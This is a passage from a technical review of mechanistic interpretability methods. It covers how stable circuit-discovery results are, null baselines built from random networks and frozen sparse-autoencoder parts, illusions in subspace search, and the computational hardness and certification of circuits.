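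InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. Eighty-five follow RASP programs, and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit, which finds the repeated name, passes on its position, and raises the scores of all other names. Each of these steps corresponds to a whole layer, so the answer key for that network shows which layers matter but not which heads.

### How the main methods rank

Gupta and colleagues ran five searches on 16 of the networks: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing, one that learns masks for components and one that learns masks for edges. ACDC clearly beat the component version of subnetwork probing. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. An earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues, which relied partly on circuits worked out by hand, was much less conclusive. EAP-IG was competitive with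 ACDC, while EAP performed poorly, as expected from its trouble with flat slopes.

This ranking doesn't provide an error rate for ordinary language models, where there are reasons to expect more misses. InterpBench's training discourages backup components, because a backup that restored the original answer after a swap would make the output differ from the program's and raise the penalty. Each network also performs only one task, which Gupta and colleagues say leaves it with too few features to show superposition.

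InterpBench networks do resemble normally trained ones in other respects. For 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues disabled the components that ACDC rejected at a range of thresholds and measured the remaining accuracy. The accuracy of InterpBench networks correlated more closely with that of normally trained networks than the accuracy of compiled networks did.

Even with the penalties, a component outside the circuit can add a constant to the output, so a search that replaces activations with zeros may wrongly include it in the circuit.

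The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, covers larger models. Most of its circuit scores measure faithfulness at several circuit sizes, because nobody knows the true circuits of those models. MIB also includes a network from InterpBench whose true circuit is known, so it can score that network's edges directly. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, and other attribution methods are competitive. This is a good reason to use EAP-IG to find faithful circuits, but it is weak evidence that those circuits are complete, since ACDC's circuit for the OR gate was perfectly faithful and still lacked an input.

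The ranking can also reverse on a different task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested both methods on copying a word from earlier in a text. In Pythia-410M, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 9% for EAP-IG circuits of the same size. EAP-IG needed three times as many edges to reach 58%. The researchers explain that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the edges it keeps may not connect into a working circuit.

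### When several circuits are correct

An answer key with one circuit is misleading if the network contains several that work. Take a network that should answer "yes" if exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, a-b), \quad h_2 = \max(0, b-a), \quad h_3 = a+b, \quad h_4 = \max(0, a+b-1).$$

The network computes $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ and outputs "yes" if the result exceeds ½. The first two neurons are enough on their own, since one detects $a$ without $b$ and the other detects $b$ without $a$. The last two are also enough, because $h_3$ detects that at least one input is present and $h_4$ detects that both are. These two circuits share no neurons and use different algorithms. In total, six of the 16 subsets of neurons give the correct output for all four inputs when the other neurons are set to zero.

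One circuit can have several interpretations too. In the second circuit, $h_3$ can be interpreted as an OR gate or as a count of the active inputs. Both interpretations predict the circuit's answer correctly, even if a researcher swaps in the value of $h_3$ or $h_4$ from a different input.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the 2025 enumeration study by Méloux, Portet and colleagues, found the same problem in small networks trained on logical functions. The researchers listed every circuit that reproduced the network, then every algorithm that could describe each circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from candidate algorithms and looking for matching places in the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this the most systematic demonstration of the problem and report that many candidates passed in both directions and that the number grew dramatically with network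 size.

The study tested every candidate, so a search failure can't explain the result. Sampling error can't explain it either when the test covers all possible inputs, as in the four-neuron example. But the networks were tiny, so the study doesn't establish how many equivalent circuits a language model has for a given task.

### Repeating the search on resampled data

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but researchers can rerun a search and measure how much its result changes. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML 2026), using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, and the date task, known as "greater-than".

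The analysis began with the scores of individual edges in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of exact patching effects across inputs was often close to half the mean. This variation is a property of the network, since an edge may matter more in some sentences than in others. For edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean because the estimate adds error.

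Averaging over many inputs reduces this noise, but the choice of edges near the cutoff can still be unstable. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.98, and the circuit has room for only one. If each edge's score has a standard deviation across inputs equal to its mean, and the errors are independent, a sample of 1,000 inputs ranks the two edges in the wrong order about a third of the time. Halving the standard deviation, as exact patching might, reduces this to about 18%. A circuit with many edges near the cutoff will therefore change from sample to sample even if every score is fairly accurate.

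Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits with the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating how much a result depends on the sample. They ran EAP-IG on 100 datasets, each the same size as the original and made by drawing examples from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Each new dataset therefore repeats some of the original examples and leaves out about 37% of them.

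The mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges have this overlap if they share 72 edges and each has 28 that the other lacks, since $72/128 \approx 0.56$. The mean was 0.79 when the researchers used newly generated datasets instead, and 0.80 when they used paraphrased prompts. The table gives the results by task and model, along with the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

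| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new data | Overlap, paraphrased | Error, bootstrap | Error, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
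| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The average of 0.56 combines very different cases. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 Small on agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge, and without it the average falls to 0.50. But half of the bootstrap averages come from circuits that disagree with the full model on at least 66% of inputs, and a researcher would probably reject those as unfaithful even if they were stable. GPT-2 Small on IOI is closer to normal use. Its circuits had about 20 edges and matched the model on 89% of inputs. Two 20-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.67 share 16 edges.

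Méloux and colleagues interpret the higher overlap on new and paraphrased data as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges, but the comparison doesn't clearly support this. The bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples, so bootstrap datasets and new datasets of the same size should produce similar overlap. Llama's IOI circuits also disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap runs but only 15% in the runs on new data. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so something else about the two sets of runs may have differed.

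### Changing the settings

The researcher's choice of settings can change a circuit even more than the data do. For Llama Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and replacement activation, and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit of the seven. On greater-than, the circuit from one combination had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. Their difference in size explains part of this, because the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six edges that shared one.

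The two greater-than circuits had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19, and five of the seven settings gave an error of 0.20, with circuits of 10 to 23 edges. An empty circuit, in which every edge is set to its corrupted value, might score about the same, in which case none of these circuits would explain much. Scoring an empty circuit would test this.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 Small on the greater-than task and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so every circuit left out the same 32,027 edges. The circuits varied much more in which of the remaining edges they included. Only 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only a handful in more than 80%.

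Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable and want the field to discuss this threshold. Two 100-edge circuits must share at least 89 edges to exceed 0.8. The threshold is stricter for small circuits, since two seven-edge circuits that share six edges score only 0.75. In the bootstrap experiments, only the single-edge circuit passed.

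The Jaccard index also gives every edge the same weight, so a circuit with a stable core can fail a stability test if many of its minor edges change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that instability doesn't prove that the circuit isn't unique, since small samples or inaccurate scores may cause some of the instability.

### A more stable score

Two papers from June 2026 respond to these findings. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the instability to EAP-IG ranking some edges in the wrong order, and they designed their method, CEAP, to correct this. From about 10,000 examples of each task, they drew four samples of 1,000, with no example repeated within a sample. They ran both methods on each sample and compared each method's four circuits in pairs. The tests covered IOI, agreement and greater-than in four models, the largest of which was Pythia-2.8B.

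CEAP's circuits generally overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. Both methods used 200 interpolation steps, so a finer calculation doesn't explain CEAP's advantage. However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because both methods score edges while the whole input changes, whereas the faithfulness test holds the rejected edges at their corrupted values.

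CEAP therefore reduces noise in the scores, but it can't remove real differences between inputs or move scores near the cutoff further from it. Its results aren't comparable with the 0.56 because Wu and colleagues used subsamples instead of the bootstrap and ran a separate search for each sentence template.

The same task can produce different circuits when the wording changes, so the templates were separated. In a run of CEAP on 1,000 individual agreement sentences in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within each group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. A search that averages over all the templates would mix the two kinds of circuit, and the result could depend on how many sentences of each type were in the sample.

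In one case, a circuit found on one template gave the wrong result on another. Wu and colleagues found one circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and", which needs a plural verb, and another for "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular one, such as "knows". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164. On the second sentence, the full model gave singular verbs 12 percentage points more probability than plural ones. With only the circuit from the first sentence active, the model gave plural verbs 22 percentage points more probability than singular ones.

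Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, because this sparsity might force the templates to share a circuit. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the mean overlap between circuits for different templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model with the most similar test loss. This overlap was higher in sparser models, but so was the overlap between circuits for different tasks.

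Some of the variation in faithfulness from one sentence to another is harmless. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it becomes extreme when the full model's effect is close to zero. Suppose the full model's effects on two sentences are 1.00 and 0.01, and a circuit falls short by 0.05 on both. The relative errors are 0.05 and 5, which average about 2.5. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the total shortfall by the total effect instead, which gives an error of about 0.1 and better reflects how close the circuit came.

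### Different edges, same behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues respond to the instability differently, arguing that circuits with different edges can be versions of one mechanism. In their copying task, the input is five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed condition that sampled from all four. They ran ACDC on three separate samples for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

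The circuits varied most in the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, where three circuits from the same condition shared only 21–27% of their edges. But across the five models, circuits were on average 99–102% as accurate on another sample from the same band as on their own sample.

The researchers then looked at edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition. If these edges handled rare words, for example, they should help more with rare words than with common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges specific to one condition raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. Only 1% of the condition-specific edges appeared in all three samples, which suggests that ACDC had picked among interchangeable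 routes.

Keeping only the edges that appear in every run can break the circuit if different runs kept different routes. In models larger than Pythia-70M, edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict intersection had lost. A majority vote can fail in a similar way if there are many routes. If each run kept one of three equivalent routes at random, a majority vote over many runs would usually reject all three.

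Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran their tests on networks with two distinct mechanisms, to check that the tests would not find every circuit interchangeable. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. In six networks, disabling the attention heads in the later layers impaired only the copying, and disabling the MLPs there impaired only the memorized answers. The circuits ACDC found for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a real difference, at least when it is this large.

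The circuits from the word-frequency experiment weren't fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands were 92% accurate on the higher-frequency bands, but circuits from the higher bands were only 72% accurate on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, since the low-frequency circuits had more edges. A replication on subject–verb agreement supports their explanation. In that task, the low-frequency circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

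Two circuits can perform equally well but use different mechanisms. For example, the two halves of the four-neuron network give identical answers to every input but reach them in different ways. For the copying task, the researchers ran a stronger test by replacing the full model's state at the last position with its state on a text from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the other text's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both texts came from the same band. This suggests that the models represent the answer in the same form regardless of word frequency, though they may not always compute it in the same way.

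The argument also weakens the case for separate circuits for each template, which rests mainly on low overlap. Wu and colleagues report a transfer failure for one pair of sentences, but circuits from single sentences are likely to be noisier than circuits averaged over many examples. Testing each template's averaged circuit on all the other templates would be a clearer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words but not the sentence structure, so their results don't show whether circuits for differently phrased prompts are interchangeable.

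## Running the search where there is nothing to find

A circuit that comes back on every run can still be an artefact of the method, and a null baseline can expose this.

The best-known example is a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner in 2009. It seemed to respond to social emotions because the analysis tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% significance threshold, 10,000 tests on noise give about 500 false positives.

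*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the mistake with a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early language model. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the main directions in its activations correlate with whether the review is positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations. Other false findings remain after the correction because they are large compared with chance, and look small only when compared with results from a random network.

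### Choosing what to randomize

To turn the comparison into a test, a researcher makes $B$ randomized versions, runs the whole analysis on each, and counts the number $k$ that score at least as well as the original. The p-value is

$$\frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

With 20 versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Running 20 versions takes little compute for a linear classifier but a lot for sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each of theirs, so 20 would take about ten days.

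What the test shows depends on what the researcher randomizes:

| Randomized | Left intact | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Network and activations | The activations are related to the labels |
| All the network's weights | Architecture and input text | Training created the structure |
| Weights above the word vectors | Trained word vectors | The later layers added the structure |
| Dictionary | Trained network | The score depends on what the dictionary learned |
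| Choice of edges | Trained network, circuit size | These edges matter more than others |

A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *The Dead Salmons*, linear classifiers trained on BERT's activations predicted the sentiment of a review far better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish them, at any layer, from classifiers trained on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of the model. When the task was to label parts of speech, only classifiers trained on the middle layers beat those trained on the random copies. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

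A third experiment kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and by the final layers the trained network explained clearly more than that. If the researchers had randomized the word vectors as well, they would have attributed to the later layers geographic information that the word vectors already contained.

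### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomized parts of the dictionary. They trained three restricted versions of each SAE on the same data as the full one:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the dictionary directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the detectors are random and never change. Only their thresholds and the dictionary directions learn.
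- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The restricted versions came close to full training on three common tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests causal editing. These figures use the best restricted version for each test. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The two columns before the editing column show probing with one latent and with five.

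| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The version that does best on probing does worst on editing. With one latent, the Frozen Decoder keeps 87% of the fully trained SAE's probing advantage over guessing, which scores 0.50. This is a serious problem for the one-latent test. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match any given concept by luck, which is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the dead salmon study.

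The Soft-Frozen Decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start has the form

$$0.8\,s + 0.6\,u,$$

where $s$ is the starting direction and $u$ is any perpendicular direction of length 1. Training is free to choose $u$. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. By luck alone, the nearest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to point exactly at a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, but a latent doesn't have to point exactly at a feature to be useful for editing it.

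The paper's own results show that this freedom matters. As the minimum cosine rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. When the directions started at random in the same way but could not move, the score was 0.56. The one-latent probing score stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 throughout. This fits Chanin's finding that shuffling the dictionary directions hardly affects probing but ruins RAVEL scores. The soft-frozen result is good evidence that RAVEL tolerates large errors in direction, but it gives little reason to think random directions would be enough.

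Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because of how ordinary SAEs train. After 5% of training, most of one SAE's directions had barely moved, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They suspect that SAEs get most of their reconstruction quality from small adjustments to a random dictionary.

The other two versions also contain some learned structure. The Frozen Decoder in the table draws its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which raises its explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. And every version reads activations from a trained network. If that network places related texts close together, even a random detector with a high threshold may respond to a recognizable group of them. This could explain why about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation, where guessing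 gives 0.5.

In the other settings, the editing scores provide very little information. RAVEL averages two things, whether the edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the restricted ones scored 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama 3 8B, one restricted SAE had an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. The restricted SAEs match the trained ones here mainly because the trained ones barely work for editing.

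"Match" is also too strong a word for the results overall. With three seeds per setting, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With so few seeds, a gap that isn't significant may still be real. Korznikov and colleagues describe the five-latent probing gaps, of 3% to 8%, as marginal. But on layer 19 of Gemma, the error rate is 10% with full training and 17% without it.

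### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the network instead and trained ordinary TopK SAEs on its activations. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they did the same but kept the trained word vectors, and in a third they used the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each word's vector with random noise, drawn afresh every time the word appeared.

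In Pythia-6.9B, the automated interpretation scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomized networks. In the smallest models, the randomized networks scored lower.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different words. In the trained network, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized networks it stayed low, so most latents responded to only one or a few words.

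Several replies in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, build on this difference. Latents that fire on a single word are the easiest to describe and predict, so a random network full of them gets a high score. One commenter blames the evaluation method and bets that the features of random networks would look much worse on inspection. Another points out that Anthropic tried this in 2023 with a one-layer model and found many single-word features in the random version, but could make little sense of the rest.

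These replies are convincing about the latents, but they concede the point about the score, which is all that Heap and colleagues claim. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture things in trained networks that random networks lack, but that a high average score doesn't show that they do.

It would also be wrong to call the single-word latents false discoveries about the activations. Suppose each activation vector is a sparse sum of word directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. A random layer that multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$ produces

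$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is the same sparse sum with new directions. The words really are in there, and an SAE that finds them has done its job. The error lies in concluding that training put them there. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that these can make even dense random inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

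### Searching for the subspace that carries a variable

Some searches start from a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. A researcher might suspect that a network completing the "Mary and John" sentences stores whether the repeated name came first or second, and want to know where. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction, or a subspace with a few dimensions, that holds this variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, treats such variables as spread over many neurons, so the search can't test neurons one by one.

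The search learns a rotation of the activation space. For a pair of inputs A and B, it rotates both activation vectors, copies the first few coordinates from A to B, rotates back, and lets the network finish its work on B. The correct output is the one the hypothesized algorithm would give on B if its variable had the value from A. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make that output more likely, and the network's own weights stay fixed. The final score, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the correct output. With a single coordinate, the swap amounts to

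$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v,$$

where $v$ is the learned direction, of length 1.

Because the search optimizes the effect of an intervention, it can build a mechanism that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how. Take a variable $x$ that is 1 on input A and −1 on input B. It reaches the output directly, and the network also has a component with two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The output is

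$$x + 2h_2.$$

The first unit copies $x$, but the rest of the network doesn't use the copy. The second unit could change the output but is always 0. The component therefore doesn't contribute to the behaviour, and replacing both its activations with those from A leaves the output on B at −1.

The activations are $(1, 0)$ on A and $(-1, 0)$ on B, so swapping from A to B along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, adds $(1, 1)$ to B's activations and gives $(0, 1)$. The output becomes $-1 + 2 = 1$, the same as on A. The swap from B to A also works, so the diagonal has an accuracy of 100%. It combines the first unit, which carries information about $x$ but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call the second direction dormant. A better optimizer would only find the diagonal more reliably, so this is a failure of the objective.

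This illusion can easily arise in MLP layers. The hidden layer of each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on later layers. In the name-completion task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the name's position, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They found similar directions in a task about recalling facts. They also found a direction for the name's position that further experiments on the mechanism confirmed. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than MLP layers.

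The toy example suggests swapping the whole component as a quick check. If that has no effect but swapping one direction inside it does, the direction is suspect. The check isn't conclusive, because two directions in a component could both carry the variable and normally cancel out. The toy component can be described that way too, with the two diagonals as the cancelling pair. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair, which is what their results would otherwise imply.

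In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argue that Makelov and colleagues' definition would count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the illusions found in practice come from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The first objection has some force if a direction counts as an illusion because part of it has no effect. Suppose both units copied $x$ and the output were simply $h_2$. Half of the diagonal would still have no effect, but swapping along it would change a unit that really does carry $x$ to the output. So a part with no effect proves little. The evidence for an illusion is that the part that does affect the output doesn't normally vary with the variable.

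### Maps that can align anything

Rotations are a restricted kind of map, and some researchers want to allow curved maps too, because networks may not store every variable along straight directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, any network aligns perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations.

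That assumption explains much of the result. If the activations still identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from them and put it in its own coordinate. After the swap, the map's inverse can produce activations that make the network give the required answer. Because the map does this computation, the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, where their maps reached 100% accuracy on the name-completion task. Their maps also fitted the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. On a simpler task about whether pairs of items are equal, flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy in random networks, and the differences that earlier work had reported between layers disappeared.

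This theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but they can still lead to false discoveries, since the diagonal in the toy component is itself linear. A researcher who uses only linear maps will also miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they found that simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy as training went on, which suggests a practical comparison. A researcher could fit maps of increasing complexity to both the trained network and a random copy, and report the gap in accuracy at each level, because a score of 100% isn't evidence of learned structure if the random copy also gets 100%.

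### Random circuits of the same size

For circuits, the usual null is a random set of edges of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to test the edges that ACDC had selected in their copying task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains edges it doesn't need. Some of these tests compare the circuit with randomly drawn ones. Of six circuits from the literature, those hard-coded into a network met the criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

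A search can easily find a circuit that beats random ones. Suppose a behaviour needs one particular chain of three edges. A random circuit with 2% of the network's edges contains all three with probability $0.02^3$, or eight in a million. Nearly every random circuit therefore fails completely, and a search that finds any working route will beat them. Random circuits that connect the input to the output, or that use the same components as the one the search found, would be a harder test.

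Méloux and colleagues also note that the tests take the circuit as given. In practice, a search has picked it from a vast number of candidates. If a researcher draws 1,000 useless circuits and keeps the one that scores best on a dataset, it will beat about 99.9% of other random circuits on the same data. Testing it on new inputs removes that advantage. Running the entire search on a randomized network is a stricter test, because the search then selects from just as many candidates. This test is hard to pass, at least in tiny networks, where exhaustive enumeration has found many incompatible explanations even when the weights were random.

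### What a match or a pass is worth

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a dictionary contains the network's real features. Suppose also that a dictionary with the real features would get a high interpretability score 95% of the time, and one without them would get it 90% of the time. A high score should then raise the researcher's estimate only from 50% to 51%, so it is nearly useless as evidence.

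When a result scores no better than a null baseline, this discredits the score first. The structure may still be real, and a different test might show it. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, four designs had almost the same explained variance, though one recovered several times as many features as the rest. They present their frozen baselines as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not conclude that SAEs fail. The structure comes into doubt only when every score that supported it also fails to beat a null baseline, because then nothing supports it except the prior guess.

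Passing this kind of test shows that the result depends on whatever the researcher randomized, but not that it is complete or the only possible one. For example, ACDC's one-input circuit for the OR gate would outperform almost any random circuit. A dictionary that has absorbed "starts with S" into the latent for "short" could also outperform all three frozen versions, because comparing it with them doesn't test for absorption.

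## What can be proved about a circuit

Repeated runs and null baselines can make a circuit more or less credible, but they don't prove anything about it. Ideally, a researcher would prove that a circuit reproduces a behaviour on every input and that no smaller circuit does. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that no efficient algorithm can find such circuits in every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Two papers from 2026 prove more limited results, one about changes to the dataset and the other about inputs close to a given example.

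### Which questions are hard

Adolfi and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a component. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. In the table, a circuit "works" if it gives the network's output when all neurons outside it are set to zero.

| Task | On specified inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
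| Find a working circuit of limited size | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard (NP-complete) | Hard |
| Find a few neurons that transfer a behaviour when patched | Hard (NP-complete) | Hard |
| Find a few neurons that overlap every working circuit | Hard | Hard |
| Count the working circuits | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard |
| Find a working circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Efficient | Unknown |
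| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Efficient | Unknown |

A researcher can check a proposed circuit on specified inputs by running it. Even checking it is difficult when the claim covers all inputs, because the researcher has to rule out a disagreement between the circuit and the network on any input.

Finding a small working circuit is hard even in shallow networks, or when the circuit has only a few neurons. Even if a slightly larger circuit is acceptable, under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size.

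Some hard questions about a circuit become manageable when they are limited to a small set of components. One example is checking for backup components, which means testing whether the output is preserved when any combination of components in the set is removed. A set of 20 has about a million combinations to test, regardless of the network's size.

A circuit with at least one essential component is called quasi-minimal, and a binary search can find one. The circuit works with no components removed and fails with all of them removed. The search lists the components in any order and tests the circuit with the first half removed. If the circuit still works, the search removes more components, and if it fails, the search removes fewer. It ends at a working circuit that fails when the next component on the list is removed. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, this takes about 15 tests, but thousands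 of the remaining edges may be unnecessary.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC sometimes gives useful results because it is well suited to this easier problem. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems.

### What hardness means for a trained network

These results show that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but not necessarily on the networks people train, which may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence is against it, since existing searches often return unfaithful or oversized circuits. That evidence is weak, because a bad objective would produce the same failures even if the search problem were easy. Adolfi and colleagues also point out that NP-complete problems can be translated into logic puzzles for which good solvers exist.

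*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of helpful structure, although it concerns a classifier's inputs rather than its internal parts. The classifier reads digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to reproduce its predictions, but reproducing them on all 4.3 billion possible images requires 15. Checking whether a single input can be removed is intractable in general, but it was feasible here because the classifier is a decision tree, which divides the possible images into boxes that a program can compare directly.

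### Certifying a circuit against changes to the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ask whether a small change to the dataset could change which components a search selects. Their method works with any search:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, deleting each example with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on each subset and count how often it includes each component.
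3. Certify a component as in the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, and as out if more than $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out.

A statistical correction keeps the chance of any wrong decision caused by the random sampling below 0.1%.

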